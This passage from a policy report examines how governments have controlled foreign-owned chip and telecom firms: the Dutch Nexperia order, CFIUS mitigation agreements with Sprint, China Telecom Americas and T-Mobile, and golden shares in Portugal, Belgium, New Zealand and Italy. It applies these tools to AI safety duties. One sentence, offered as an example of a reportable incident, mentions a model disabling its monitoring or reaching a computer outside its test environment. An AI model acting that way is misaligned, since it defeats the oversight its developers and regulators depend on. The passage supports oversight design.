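China responded on October 4 with export controls on Nexperia's Chinese sites. The company was badly exposed because its factories in Germany and Britain ship most of their silicon wafers, thin discs that each hold many chips, to Asia. Plants in China, Malaysia and the Philippines then cut up the wafers and package and test the chips. Before the dispute, about 70 percent of Nexperia's shipments came from a single plant in Dongguan, the head of its Chinese business told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

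The Chinese sites now needed a license to deliver to customers, and nobody knew how long getting one would take. DLN News (2026) explained that Nexperia's chips are basic, but cars need them for headlights, airbags and anti-lock brakes. Carmakers searched for other suppliers. Honda halted production at a plant in Mexico and cut production in the United States and Canada. The law firm CMS describes the result as a production crisis across the global car industry.

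On November 1 the United States and China announced an arrangement to resume exports, under which companies could apply for exemptions. Karremans suspended his order on November 19, seven weeks after issuing it. In the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025), officials called the suspension "a constructive step" and welcomed China's measures to restore supply as a show of goodwill. Even after the suspension, Nexperia had to tell the minister if it moved production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

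Karremans also gave a less diplomatic reason for suspending the order: the Nexperia group no longer showed signs of the behavior that had prompted it. Still, the timing makes it hard to believe he would have suspended it so soon without the chip shortage. The Volt speaker accepted that the government had needed to act, but compared Karremans to a driver who floors the accelerator after forgetting to update the navigation.

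The suspension did not reunite the company. Managers at the Chinese sites had stopped taking direction from the head office in Nijmegen, which stopped sending the sites wafers in late October 2025. Nexperia accuses its Chinese units of misappropriating company seals, which authorize documents in China, and of opening unauthorized bank accounts. The Chinese business looked for wafers elsewhere and has restarted the Dongguan plant. Li (2026) reports in *One Nexperia, two supply chains?* that by August 2026 the Chinese business was speeding up its separation from the European factories.

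Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts effective October 1, 2025, because it no longer controlled them. Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026) reports that the company booked $1.18 billion in one-off losses for the year. The rest of the business held up better, with 2025 revenue down only about 1 percent to $2.04 billion and operating income of about $414 million before the one-off items.

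Both sides have since gone to court in their own countries. Wingtech is claiming 8 billion yuan ($1.12 billion) from Nexperia and others (China Daily, *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia*, 2026). A court in Dongguan has frozen about $300 million of assets (Yicai Global, *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle*, 2026). Nexperia wants $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for allegedly building a rival supply chain (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). Wingtech rejects the claim and accuses the court-appointed managers of discriminating against Chinese investors (Global Times, Chinese state media, *Wingtech rejects allegations in Nexperia's $2 billion lawsuit*, 2026).

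On November 11, 2026, the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to stop obstructing Nexperia's business and to withdraw two claims from a lawsuit in Dongguan. In one, Wingtech had asked for all of Nexperia's shares, free of charge, if the Dutch investigation continued. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that most of the court's orders carry fines of €5 million per violation or per day, up to €300 million in total. Wingtech plans to appeal and argues that the ruling has no legal effect in China.

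The court also confirmed that the officials it had appointed may look for investors. Wingtech says the officials proposed leaving it with the Chinese companies and a minority stake in everything else, which it calls expropriation. The officials deny that they are preparing to sell a majority stake in Nexperia or split it up. They argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls in several countries where Nexperia operates.

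The order's results are mixed when judged by Karremans' own aims. Nexperia's European wafer factories are still in Europe, and he maintains that they would soon have left without the order, though nobody can verify this. He also wanted a secure supply of chips for European industry, but there was a severe shortage in the months after the order. Nexperia is now adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and with outside manufacturers to replace what it lost.

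### Removing an owner and running a plant

The governments in these cases could usually decide who owned a chip company. Fujitsu and Canyon Bridge never completed their purchases, and Nexperia gave up Newport. There is much less evidence that a government can direct what happens inside a plant, partly because governments seldom tried. At Lattice and Newport, officials turned down offers of conditions or supervision. In both cases, the government did not trust the owner to keep its promises, so neither shows much about how supervision would work with an owner it did trust.

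The Dutch government tried to supervise the company but had limited power outside the Netherlands. Its order to the parent company in Nijmegen did not secure the cooperation of managers in Dongguan, who had the workers, the machines and the support of Chinese courts. Newport had been easier because the factory was in Wales and its new owner needed British approval to take it over. Enforcement against an AI company similarly depends on where its servers and engineers are. A government has a better chance of enforcing an order to stop a training run if the data center is within its borders than if the developer can continue the run abroad.

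Even inside its borders, a government would find some safety requirements easier to impose this way than others. The Dutch order let the government veto changes but deliberately left daily production alone. A similar power could block the transfer of model weights to a foreign affiliate or, if the statute covered it, the release of a new model. Testing a model for dangerous abilities would be harder to require, because skilled employees have to do the work and report the results honestly. A minister who can only refuse permission might withhold it until they do, but he would still need experts who can tell a good test from a poor one.

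Retaliation depends on what the owner's home country controls. China made no comparable response to the Newport order, although Wingtech was the owner there too. In the Dutch case, China could block chips that carmakers on several continents needed within weeks. American investors hold much of the equity in the leading American AI developers, so the United States could act against most of those owners without provoking a foreign government. An order against SoftBank or a Gulf state's fund would be riskier, especially if the investor's home country also hosted data centers that the developer used.

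## Mitigation agreements in telecoms: writing duties and checking them

American officials rejected mitigation terms for Lattice, but they have been more willing to supervise foreign-owned telephone companies. Many of the owners are from allied countries such as Germany and Japan. The carriers also need a public license, which gives the government a second source of leverage over them. Mitigation agreements generally have no end date, and they are the ownership tool closest to a safety requirement.

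### Typical terms and how officials check them

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 19 agreements for *Foreign Investment in the U.S.* (2024). Most relied on the same few terms, though these agreements may not be typical of the rest.

| Term | Agreements with the term | How officials check it |
|---|---|---|
| Security staff whom the government approves | 17 of 19 | Officials interview the candidates, who must report any violations once appointed |
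| Government access to sites, records and employees | 16 of 19 | Officials visit, inspect systems and question staff, often with technical experts |
| Written security policies | 11 of 19 | Officials approve the drafts and can demand changes |
| Outside auditors or monitors | 8 of 19 | Officials can reject the firm and comment on its plan, while the company pays |

A security officer handles daily compliance, while a security director sits on the board and watches its larger decisions. One agreement gave the company 14 days to nominate a security officer, who had to be an American citizen with no other nationality and eligible for a Secret-level clearance. An auditor checks the company's past compliance, while a monitor works alongside the company and reports to the government as events happen.

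These people oversee the limits that the agreement exists to impose. A company might have to keep the foreign owner's staff away from certain data, or get approval before it buys network equipment. An inspector can check a limit on access by comparing the list of people with permission against the system's logs, which record who opened what and when. This check works only if the logs are complete and someone reads them.

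Defense Department officials told GAO that when a company has agreed to keep supplying a product, they may only need to confirm that it still makes the product. Checking agreements about data takes more work because they contain more technical restrictions. Data can also be copied without removing the original, so a breach may go unnoticed.

The government gets much of its information from the company, which employs the security officer and pays the auditor. This arrangement can fail if the owners oppose it. In a case that CFIUS resolved in 2024 with an $8.5 million penalty, a company's majority shareholders had arranged the removal of all its independent directors. This left the government without the security director and the board security committee it relied on to oversee compliance.

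### SoftBank's purchase of Sprint

SoftBank, now OpenAI's largest foreign shareholder, accepted an agreement of this kind in 2013, when it bought control of the American mobile carrier Sprint. The takeover was worth $20.1 billion when CFIUS cleared it in May, according to Fox Business' *Sprint, SoftBank Ink Key Security Pact With U.S. Amid China Jitters*. American officials were particularly worried about Chinese equipment. Sprint was trying to take over an affiliate, Clearwire, whose network contained equipment from China's Huawei.

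Sprint had to give a board seat to an independent security director, who would oversee compliance and serve as the government's contact, according to eWeek's *Sprint, Softbank Enter National Security Agreement, Move on to FCC*. The post went to Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and formerly the top US military officer. He would sit on a four-member national security committee whose members all needed government approval, according to unnamed sources in International Business Times' *Softbank's Sprint Takeover Clears Security Hurdle In Deal With US*.

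The agreement also gave the government a one-time right to make Sprint remove certain network equipment by the end of 2016 if Sprint gained control of Clearwire. International Business Times put the possible cost at about $1 billion. The government also gained a continuing right to review and approve certain network suppliers, according to Next TV's *SoftBank/Sprint Deal Clears CFIUS Review*. Some news reports described this right too broadly, as a veto over Sprint's equipment purchases.

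DISH Network, a satellite television company that wanted to buy Sprint itself, called the agreement weak and argued that a security director does little to stop cyberattacks, because "hacking on the ground is not often detected in the boardroom." DISH had an interest in making the deal look dangerous, but it was right about the limits of a board seat. A director can ask whether the network is secure and report a bad answer, but can't see an intrusion directly.

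The equipment terms were stronger because officials could check them without trusting Sprint's judgment. An inspector can go and see whether a base station comes from Huawei. Supplier approval also helped because Sprint had to come to the government before it installed the equipment, so officials did not have to discover a problem afterward.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses carriers, reviewed the sale separately and approved it in July. Other groups had asked it to attach conditions. The Crow Creek Sioux Tribe, for example, wanted Sprint to cooperate over unused radio spectrum on the tribe's reservation. The FCC replied that this issue was not specific to the deal and belonged in a general rulemaking that was already open. CFIUS faces a similar limit, since its conditions must address a risk that the deal creates.

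### China Telecom Americas

China Telecom Americas, the US subsidiary of a carrier owned by the Chinese state, provides the best evidence of what happens when nobody checks an agreement. It held an FCC license to carry calls and data between the United States and other countries. In 2007 it gave the US government a letter of assurances, a short form of mitigation agreement, promising to protect American customers' records and notify officials of certain changes.

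Team Telecom, an informal group of officials from the Justice, Homeland Security and Defense departments, was responsible for checking those promises. The group advised the FCC on foreign-owned carriers. It could act even when there was no purchase to review, because its agreements were attached to licenses.

In June 2020 a US Senate subcommittee on investigations reported that Team Telecom had inspected China Telecom Americas only twice since 2007. Team Telecom had a handful of staff, no basis in statute and no deadlines for its reviews. So for most of the agreement's life, the government relied on what the company chose to report.

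The government had begun to act on both problems before the subcommittee published its findings. On April 4, 2020, President Trump turned Team Telecom into a formal committee, chaired by the attorney general, with deadlines for new applications and authority to review existing licenses. Five days later, the agencies recommended that the FCC revoke China Telecom Americas' license, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *FCC Continues National Security Efforts Targeting Certain Chinese Companies*. The agencies argued that the Chinese government could exploit the company and that the company had made inaccurate statements about where it stored American records.

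The FCC revoked China Telecom Americas' license in October 2021 and gave the company 60 days to stop the services the license covered. It found that the company had broken two of the five promises in its letter. It also rejected a stricter agreement, because any agreement would depend on a company officials no longer trusted. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in December 2022.

The FCC had made compliance with the letter a condition of the license, so a broken promise put the whole business at risk. This strengthened the agreement more than a fine could, because a company can treat a fine as a cost and carry on. Even without a breach, the FCC could also act because the threat had changed since 2007. CFIUS has less room to respond to a changed threat once it has cleared a purchase. It can reopen a review if a company breaks a mitigation agreement, but only when it has no other adequate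 way to enforce the terms.

Revocation works best against a company the country can do without. China Telecom Americas was a minor carrier in the United States, and its customers could switch to other carriers. The FCC could hardly shut down a national mobile network with more than 100 million customers for breaching a security agreement, and the network's managers would know that. A frontier AI developer whose models run inside hospitals, banks and government departments would have some of the same protection.

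### T-Mobile's $60 million penalty

T-Mobile, whose majority owner is Germany's Deutsche Telekom, signed a national security agreement in 2018 in connection with its planned merger with Sprint. The merger closed in April 2020. CFIUS found that between August 2020 and June 2021, T-Mobile failed to take proper steps to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and failed to report some incidents promptly, which delayed the government's investigation. CFIUS concluded that the violations had harmed national security.

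T-Mobile blamed technical problems during the merger of the two networks. It said the problem affected information from a small number of law enforcement requests and that the data never left the law enforcement community, according to Insurance Journal's *T-Mobile Fined $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access* (2024). The company also said it had reported the matter "in a timely manner". CFIUS objected to the delay in only some of the incidents, so the two accounts may conflict less than they appear to.

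CFIUS sent T-Mobile a first penalty notice in 2023, and the public learned of the case on August 14, 2024, more than three years after the violations ended. The $60 million penalty was the largest CFIUS had disclosed and the first for which it named the company, according to Hunton's *CFIUS Fines T-Mobile $60 Million Over Unauthorized Data Access and Breach Response*. CFIUS may reveal more when a company has already made its agreement public, as T-Mobile had. In most other cases, outsiders cannot tell who broke an agreement, so customers and investors cannot respond.

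The $60 million penalty equaled about seven hours of T-Mobile's revenue. The rules then in force allowed CFIUS to fine a company up to $250,000 or the value of the transaction for each violation, whichever was greater. The merger was worth about $26 billion, so the legal limit did not keep the penalty low.

The Treasury has since raised the maximum penalty. For agreements made on or after December 26, 2024, the maximum for each violation is the greatest of $5 million, the value of the transaction, and the value of the violator's interest in the American business at the time of either the deal or the violation. The value at the time of the violation could matter a great deal in AI, where stakes have risen quickly in value. If a foreign fund bought a stake for $100 million and broke its agreement when the stake was worth $2 billion, CFIUS could seek a penalty of up to $2 billion.

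The new rule also lets CFIUS request more information to monitor compliance. According to Dechert, CFIUS can give companies as few as three business days to respond to proposed terms. That may speed up negotiations, but it leaves engineers very little time to work out whether they can meet the draft terms.

CFIUS has become more willing to impose penalties. The earliest on its public list was $1 million, in 2018. The penalties it lists for 2024 total $87.75 million, most of it from T-Mobile. One of the other companies paid $18 million after the parties failed to move sensitive assets into a protected subsidiary. The foreign buyer also agreed to sell its interest in that subsidiary.

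CFIUS responds to many violations with only a letter. It generally reserves these letters for first-time, accidental and limited breaches that did no harm to national security. Its published examples include failing to keep protected information on a separate network and failing to prevent unauthorized access to restricted intellectual property. Either mistake could lead to a theft of model weights. The harm might be irreversible even if it was the company's first breach, so a regulator concerned with AI safety would probably want to be less forgiving.

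### Too few people to check

GAO found that the number of active agreements grew from about five in 2000 to almost 230 at the end of 2022. The Defense Department aimed to assign each case officer about 15 agreements but was assigning about 27. Energy Department officials said they sometimes declined to lead monitoring of agreements in their own field because they lacked the resources.

Treasury officials thought that inspectors should generally visit a company at least once a year, but for many agreements they were managing about one visit every three years. Agencies made 79 visits in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *CFIUS Annual Report for 2024* (2025). If there were still about 230 agreements, each would again have averaged roughly one visit every three years. Officials sensibly visit complicated or troubled cases more often, and some simple ones hardly at all. But an AI developer may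 release several generations of models in the three years between visits.

Punishing a violation can also be slow. The agency that monitors an agreement can work out a plan with the company to fix the violation alone, but every CFIUS member must agree to a penalty. GAO found no written procedure for deciding on penalties together, and officials said this had delayed action. According to GAO, by April 2025 the Treasury had drafted a procedure and asked the other members for comments, but they had not adopted it. The Treasury had made more progress on ending old agreements, and CFIUS members had agreed to consider each one for termination every two years.

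Monitoring also depends on expertise. Agencies have taken Navy engineers, Army chemists and nuclear physicists on site visits to judge technical questions. To monitor an AI developer, they would need people who can examine a cluster's security or repeat a test for dangerous abilities. Some government scientists can do this work, but AI companies compete hard for the same people.

### Britain's conditions on Vodafone

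Britain used similar terms in January 2024 for a much smaller stake. Etisalat, a telecoms group controlled by the government of the United Arab Emirates, had built up a 14.6 percent stake in the British carrier Vodafone, Commsrisk reported. The two companies had signed a strategic relationship agreement that brought Etisalat's chief executive onto Vodafone's board. Britain's order, announced in the Cabinet Office's *The rights and interests conferred to Emirates Telecommunications Group Company PJSC* (2024), concerned the rights Etisalat gained under that agreement.

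Ministers were concerned because Vodafone supplies many government departments, including some that deal with national security, and helps protect the country against cyberattacks. The law firm Travers Smith points out that it also holds undersea cables between Britain and the United States. The order requires Vodafone's British business to set up a national security committee to oversee sensitive work and to meet rules on who sits on its board and committees. The companies must also notify the government if they change or end their agreement.

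Etisalat's stake in Vodafone was far below 25 percent, but it still triggered lasting duties inside Vodafone, and those duties apply to both companies. A Gulf fund with a similar stake and a board seat at a British AI developer could expect the same treatment.

But the government published only an outline. Paul Hastings' *Minority Stakes* notes that the outline does not state the notification and board requirements. Nobody outside the government and the companies can check whether Vodafone is complying, and other companies cannot copy the terms. Secrecy may be reasonable for a network that carries government traffic, but it would hurt AI safety, because researchers and rival developers could learn from what worked.

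### Which safety requirements the terms could cover

These agreements are best suited to protecting model weights, because officials already know how to write limits on access, approve the person in charge of security and inspect the logs. An agreement could also require an alarm when large files leave the cluster, and an inspector could test it by trying to set it off. At a rented data center, inspectors might have no right to enter the building unless the operator had also signed the agreement.

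Incident reporting also carries over well from telecoms to AI when the incident is a theft or an unauthorized login. T-Mobile's agreement contained a duty to report such incidents, and CFIUS could compare the dates of the incidents with the dates of the reports. Incidents of dangerous model behavior are harder to define. Engineers see odd behavior in testing every day, so an agreement would have to specify which kinds they must report and how soon. It could start by listing examples, such as a model disabling its monitoring or reaching a computer outside its test environment.

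Procedures for outside audits also exist, and they let the government reject the company's preferred auditor. But an auditor needs a specific standard to check the developer against.

Testing before release has the same problem. An agreement can require a developer to give government testers access to each new model 30 days before release, and anyone can check whether it did so. But the parties also need to know which results should delay the release. At Sprint, the manufacturer's name settled whether equipment was acceptable, but AI developers choose their own thresholds for dangerous abilities, and there is no common measure for a contract to cite. Officials could negotiate a threshold with one company, though they might have to rewrite it as models and tests change.

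An order to stop is easy to write, and compliance is fairly easy to verify. Sprint's agreement set a date for removing equipment, and the FCC gave China Telecom Americas 60 days to end its services. Inspectors could confirm from a data center's power use and job records that a large training run had ended. Agreeing in advance on what would justify the order is harder, since few developers would sign a contract that let officials halt a run worth billions of dollars at their discretion. No American statute requires a federal license to train or release a model, so the government could not threaten to revoke one if the developer refused to stop. It would have to seek a court injunction or a penalty, and the run might finish before it obtained either.

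## Golden shares in privatised telephone companies

A government can penalize a company for breaking a mitigation agreement only after the breach. A golden share can take effect earlier, because the company's articles (its charter) can make certain decisions invalid without the government's consent. Several governments created golden shares when they sold their national telephone companies in the 1990s. Some of those shares led to court cases, and others proved hard to enforce.

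### Vetoes and duties of conduct

The company's articles of association or a government decree list a golden share's special rights, and the company normally cannot abolish them without the state's consent. Portugal Telecom had 1,025,800,000 ordinary shares and 500 golden shares, according to the European Court of Justice's *La detenzione di «golden shares» nella Portugal Telecom* (2010). By the end of the privatization, the Portuguese state had sold all its shares except the 500 golden ones, which were about one in two million of the company's shares.

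Some golden shares are veto shares, which let a government refuse changes to a company's ownership, structure or main assets. The Dutch state held one in KPN, the national telephone company. KPN needed the state's approval to issue shares, merge, dissolve, or make investments that would reduce its own capital below 30 percent of its total resources.

A conduct share instead obliges the company to do specified things for its customers or the public, even if nobody proposes a sale or merger. New Zealand's Kiwi Share is the clearest example among telephone companies. One share can carry both kinds of right. A veto can stop a company from acting, but requiring it to carry out testing, reporting or audits takes a conduct obligation.

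### Portugal Telecom and the sale of Vivo

Portugal Telecom and its larger Spanish rival Telefónica each owned half of Brasilcel, a holding company that owned about 60 percent of the Brazilian mobile operator Vivo. At the start of 2010, Vivo accounted for 56 percent of Portugal Telecom's subscribers but only 8 percent of Telefónica's (Curwen 2011, *An Iberian falling out*). Telefónica wanted all of Brasilcel so that it could merge Vivo with its loss-making fixed-line business in Brazil.

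In May 2010, Telefónica offered €5.7 billion for Portugal Telecom's half, and Portugal Telecom's board refused. Telefónica raised the offer to €6.5 billion on May 31 and to €7.15 billion on June 29, the day before Portugal Telecom's shareholders met to vote. The Portuguese government asked state-owned banks that held shares to vote against the sale, but 73.9 percent of the votes were in favor, as Telefónica's *Significant Event* (2010) records. The government then used its golden shares to veto the sale.

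The Portuguese government had never used its golden shares before it vetoed the Vivo sale, according to CIOL's *Portugal blocks Vivo sale, court battle looms*. The prime minister, José Sócrates, had argued for weeks that Vivo was a strategic holding in a fast-growing Portuguese-speaking market, but the veto still surprised many investors. An analyst at the bank ING, whose fund management arm owned shares in both companies, said Portugal Telecom had been telling shareholders that the government could not use its golden shares in this situation. Portugal Telecom's board called the veto illegal during the meeting, but the meeting's chairman accepted it as valid.

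Eight days later the European Court of Justice ruled that the golden shares broke EU law, in a case the European Commission had started in 2008. The shares gave the state a veto over many important decisions, including capital increases and changes to the articles, and a say in electing a third of the directors, according to Agence Europe's *Exercising special rights attributed to Portuguese state* (2010). Portugal had told the court that it needed these rights to keep the telephone network available in a crisis, war or terrorist attack. The judges accepted that purpose but found that Portugal had never explained how the shares would serve it. Sócrates had just used them for a different purpose, to keep a stake in a Brazilian mobile operator.

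The ruling did not cancel the shares. MLex (2010) reported that a Portuguese minister immediately said the special rights would remain, and Curwen thought enforcing the judgment would probably take another two years. Telefónica had given Portugal Telecom until July 16 to accept its offer. Portugal Telecom asked for more time, and Telefónica withdrew the offer the next day, according to The Financial Express' *Telefonica gives up on PT's Vivo stake* (2010).

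On July 28 the two companies agreed on a sale for €7.5 billion, and this time the government did not object. Portugal Telecom also arranged to buy a 22.4 percent stake in Oi, another Brazilian operator, for €3.7 billion, so it kept a presence in Brazil. Connectivity Business' *Politicians defend actions in Telefonica v Portugal Telecom circus* (2010) reported that Sócrates said he had been right to use the veto.

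He had some grounds for saying so. The price rose by €350 million, or nearly 5 percent, although the true gain was smaller because Telefónica's *Agreement with Portugal Telecom* (2010) allowed it to pay €3 billion of the total in later instalments. Curwen found it odd that Telefónica would pay more than shareholders had already accepted, unless the government had agreed to drop its objection. If so, Sócrates had used the veto to bargain. The veto won Portugal Telecom better terms but did not keep Vivo under Portuguese ownership.

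A year later Portugal gave up its special rights in Portugal Telecom and two energy companies. The €78 billion international rescue that saved the country from bankruptcy required this, according to *Golden Shares in PT Officially Revoked* (Perdigao, 2011).

### What the EU court accepts

The EU treaties ban restrictions on the movement of capital between member states and between them and the rest of the world. In the KPN case, the European Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 28 September 2006* (2006) explained why a golden share can be such a restriction even though it does not stop anyone from buying stock. Investors get less influence than their money would normally buy, and the share price may fall if the state blocks a decision that would have helped the company.

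A government can justify the restriction if it protects an important public interest and goes no further than necessary. A government that writes its rights into a company's articles of association is still subject to this test. Britain unsuccessfully defended its special share in the airport company BAA by arguing that the articles were a matter of private company law.

The main telecom rulings, with the Belgian energy case for comparison, came out as follows.

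| Ruling | Company | Public interest the government relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Two Belgian gas and pipeline companies | Energy supplies in a crisis | Lawful |
| 2003 | Telefónica (Spain) | Telephone service in a crisis | Unlawful, because officials had very broad discretion and investors could not tell when they would refuse |
| 2006 | KPN (Netherlands) | None | Unlawful |
| 2010 | Portugal Telecom | Telephone network in a crisis, war or terrorist attack | Unlawful, because Portugal showed no real threat and set no criteria for using its rights |

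Spain's power over Telefónica came from a statute rather than a share, but the court applied the same reasoning. Telefónica, which complained about Portugal's veto in 2010, had therefore once had similar protection at home. The Dutch government cited no public interest to justify its KPN share because it had promised to use the share only to protect its own interests as a large shareholder.

Italy lost two court cases over its special rights in Telecom Italia. After the first ruling, in 2000, Italy set out criteria for using the rights, but in 2009 the court found the criteria too vague. Italy later replaced the special rights with a statute.

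Belgium won its golden share case, although Curwen wrote that every such case had ended in a ruling against the government. It held golden shares in SNTC, which owned pipelines, and Distrigaz, which supplied gas. The companies had to notify the energy minister before they sold their main pipelines and storage facilities, pledged them as security or changed their use. The minister then had 21 days to object.

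The minister could also appoint two representatives to each board. They had no vote, but if a decision conflicted with national energy policy, they had four working days to ask the minister to annul it. Their request suspended the decision, which became final if the minister did not annul it within eight working days.

In *Commission v Belgium* (2002), the European Court of Justice accepted these rights partly because the companies did not need permission in advance. The minister could intervene only over strategic assets and related management decisions, only when energy policy was at risk, and only within strict deadlines. He also had to give formal reasons, which a court could review.

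A year later the European Court of Justice's *The Court Finds Against the Spanish and United Kingdom Rules Regulating Special Shares* (2003) set out a test for systems that do require permission in advance. The criteria must be objective, non-discriminatory and known to companies beforehand, and anyone affected must be able to go to court. The court said that the ten-year limit on Spain's system did not make it lawful.

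The Commission's more basic objection to Belgium's shares was that a veto can only block decisions, so it cannot guarantee gas supplies, whereas licenses or precise standards for the companies might. The judges replied that long-term planning or licenses might not allow a fast enough response in an emergency, and that detailed standards could restrict the companies even more than a narrow veto. That reasoning works for pipelines, because a minister who blocks their sale keeps them available. It is less convincing when the government needs a company to do new work. The case also provides little evidence of how well the veto worked, because Belgium told the Commission in 1998 that it had never used its special rights.

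### New Zealand's Kiwi Share

New Zealand sold its national telephone company, Telecom, in September 1990. The buyers, two American telephone companies and two local partners, paid NZ$4.25 billion, according to *Corporatisation and breakup of the Post Office*, an entry in Te Ara, the country's official encyclopedia. The government kept a single preference share, the Kiwi Share, to reassure people who worried about what private owners would do.

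The share required Telecom to keep offering free local calls to residential customers, to charge rural homes no more than urban ones for a line, and to keep its home telephone service as widely available as it had been on November 1, 1989. According to *Uncertainty and Regulation*, the price of renting a line could not rise faster than inflation unless the cap would "unreasonably" impair Telecom's profits.

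Customers could check much of the company's compliance themselves, because a charge for a local call would appear on their phone bill. But only the government could enforce the terms of the golden share. The finance minister held the share on behalf of the state, so a politician had to decide whether to confront one of the country's most important companies.

The 1990 terms promised "a local free-calling option" for all residential customers but did not specify whether a computer's call to an internet provider counted. In the late 1990s Telecom planned to charge customers 2 cents a minute for internet calls unless they dialed a number with a new prefix, 0867. The company argued that internet traffic was congesting the network and might even block emergency calls.

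Barton reported in *Between the lines*, a newspaper column that strongly opposed the plan, that the government's own lawyers had advised that the charge was very likely a breach. But the finance minister, Sir William Birch, leaned toward Telecom's view that the promise covered only voice calls, and had not used his powers when Barton wrote. The government had a clear right to object, but using it depended on one minister's willingness to act.

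In 2000 a ministerial inquiry recommended a law to enforce the Kiwi Share. Telecom New Zealand said it had met its obligations and offered to renegotiate. In *Heavy-Handed Inquiry Report Disappointing*, the company insisted that the share was a contract and refused to let it become an "open-ended obligation" whose costs could keep growing. The worry was reasonable, because Telecom had agreed to provide telephone calls and now faced demands to upgrade rural lines for data.

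The government and Telecom signed a new agreement in December 2001, alongside a new Telecommunications Act. The New Zealand Government's *Government announces updated Kiwi Share obligation* (2001) explains that free local calls now expressly included standard internet and fax calls. Telecom also had two years to make 99 percent of its residential lines capable of carrying data at 9.6 kilobits per second, at an estimated cost of NZ$100 million. It had to meet detailed standards for things like dial tone and emergency calls, and report on its performance.

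The Act gave monitoring and enforcement to a specialist, the Telecommunications Commissioner. Other telephone companies would help pay any net cost of Telecom's duties, and the Commissioner could withhold their contributions if Telecom fell short. This gave Telecom a financial reason to comply, and the government no longer had to choose between a public fight and doing nothing. The original clause stayed in Telecom's articles but had no effect while the new agreement was in force. By then the duties depended more on the statute and the regulator than on the share.

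### What the two kinds could do at an AI developer

New Zealand set its terms before it sold Telecom, so the buyers knew about the duty to offer free local calls when they decided what to bid. The owners of OpenAI and Anthropic bought their shares without any such duties.

If a government did obtain a veto share, it could use the share to help protect model weights. Weights are strategic assets much as pipelines are, and a Belgian-style right could stop a developer from selling them, pledging them to a lender or transferring them to a foreign affiliate. It would not prevent theft, because the minister can only block transactions that the developer reports.

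A veto share could also block a release if the articles listed releases among the decisions it covers. Belgium's 21-day deadline for objecting might be too short for government testers to examine a new model, so they would want access before the developer gave formal notice. Stopping a training run would be harder, because a board may approve the budget months before anyone sees a dangerous ability in the model, and the deadline would have passed by then. The articles would have to let the government object again when test results changed.

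Testing, incident reporting and outside audits fit a conduct share better, because its terms can require a company to do them. But customers cannot police these duties as they could free local calls, because their bills would not show that a developer had skipped a test for biological dangers or failed to report a theft. A conduct share would need something like the Telecommunications Commissioner from the start, with staff who can inspect test records and impose penalties without a minister's approval.

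The wording would also become outdated quickly. A duty to test every model "before release" might not cover a model that the developer uses only inside the company, or weekly changes to a model after its release. Within ten years of the sale, Telecom and the government argued over what counted as a call, and AI changes faster than telephones did. Developers might also ask for an exception like the one in Telecom's price cap, for duties that hurt profits too much. Such an exception would weaken the share most when a safety test was about to delay a valuable product.

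In the EU, a golden share in an AI developer would also have to pass the court's tests. A right to block any model that ministers consider unsafe would probably fail, for much the same reason Portugal's rights did. A government would have a better case if it specified in advance the danger, such as substantial help with making a pathogen, and the test results that would justify a veto. It would then need evaluators who could explain those results to a judge.

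## Golden powers: Italy's statutory control over telecoms and chips

Italy replaced its golden shares with a statute in March 2012, after losing twice at the European Court of Justice over its special rights in Telecom Italia. Forvis Mazars' *The reform of the "Golden Power" and the balance of the transaction* describes the result as a set of powers to veto a transaction, oppose it or impose requirements on it. These powers apply to any company with strategic assets, whereas each golden share gave ministers a say in a single privatized company.

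The statute, *Decreto-legge del 15/03/2012 n. 21* (Gazzetta Ufficiale, 2012), has separate articles on defense and national security, on 5G mobile networks, and on energy, transport and communications. In 2020 Italy extended the last of these articles to other sectors on an EU list, including AI, semiconductors, and data processing and storage.

### What companies must notify

Buyers from outside the EU must generally notify the government when they acquire at least 10 percent of the votes in a strategic company. Buyers from other EU countries must usually notify it only if they gain control, a duty that lawmakers added in 2020, according to the law firm Andersen (2026).

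Companies must also notify the government of some of their own decisions, such as merging, selling a business, moving the head office abroad or changing the company's stated purpose. They have ten days from the board or shareholder vote to do so, and they must wait for an answer before carrying out the decision.

The government normally has 45 days to respond. This period is paused while it waits for information, and the transaction can go ahead if the government misses the deadline. A coordination group of officials from the ministries and the national cybersecurity agency can clear a filing if all its members agree, but only the cabinet can impose conditions or a veto. A company that fails to notify, or breaks a condition, risks a fine of up to twice the value of the transaction and at least 1 percent of the combined yearly turnover of the companies involved.

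Unlike CFIUS, Italian ministers can act without a foreign buyer. In October 2025 they imposed conditions on Avio, an Italian rocket maker, because it was raising capital by offering new shares to its existing shareholders. In December they imposed conditions on the defense company Leonardo, which was licensing secure satellite navigation technology to the EU and the European Space Agency. The Presidenza del Consiglio dei ministri's *Relazione in materia di poteri speciali per l'anno 2025* (2026), the prime minister's annual report to parliament, includes both cases, as well as the Italian bank UniCredit's offer for another Italian bank, Banco BPM.

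Ministers can also approve an investment but block a contract that comes with it. In 2022 they let the Chinese company Efort raise its stake in Robox, an Italian robotics company, but vetoed a technology transfer agreement, as investingLive (2022) reported. At the end of 2024 they vetoed a joint venture between the Italian start-up Manta Aircraft and a Chinese aviation group. The Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, upheld that veto in March 2026, according to the law firm ADVANT Nctm. A government with similar powers over an AI developer could let the developer accept a foreign fund's investment but stop it from giving the fund a copy of its model weights.

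### Telecom Italia and Vivendi

The best-known dispute over the law concerned Telecom Italia. Vivendi, a French media group, was the company's largest shareholder with about 24 percent, and in 2017 its candidates won two thirds of the board seats. Consob, the Italian market regulator, ruled that Vivendi now had de facto control of the company, which Vivendi denied.

The government imposed conditions on Telecom Italia in a decree of October 16, 2017. In May 2018 it fined the company €74.3 million for failing to report Vivendi's control in time. Telecom Italia, now called TIM, replied that it had never decided to dispose of any strategic assets. TIM (2018) added in a statement that its relationship with a shareholder had "nothing to do with the company's notification obligations".

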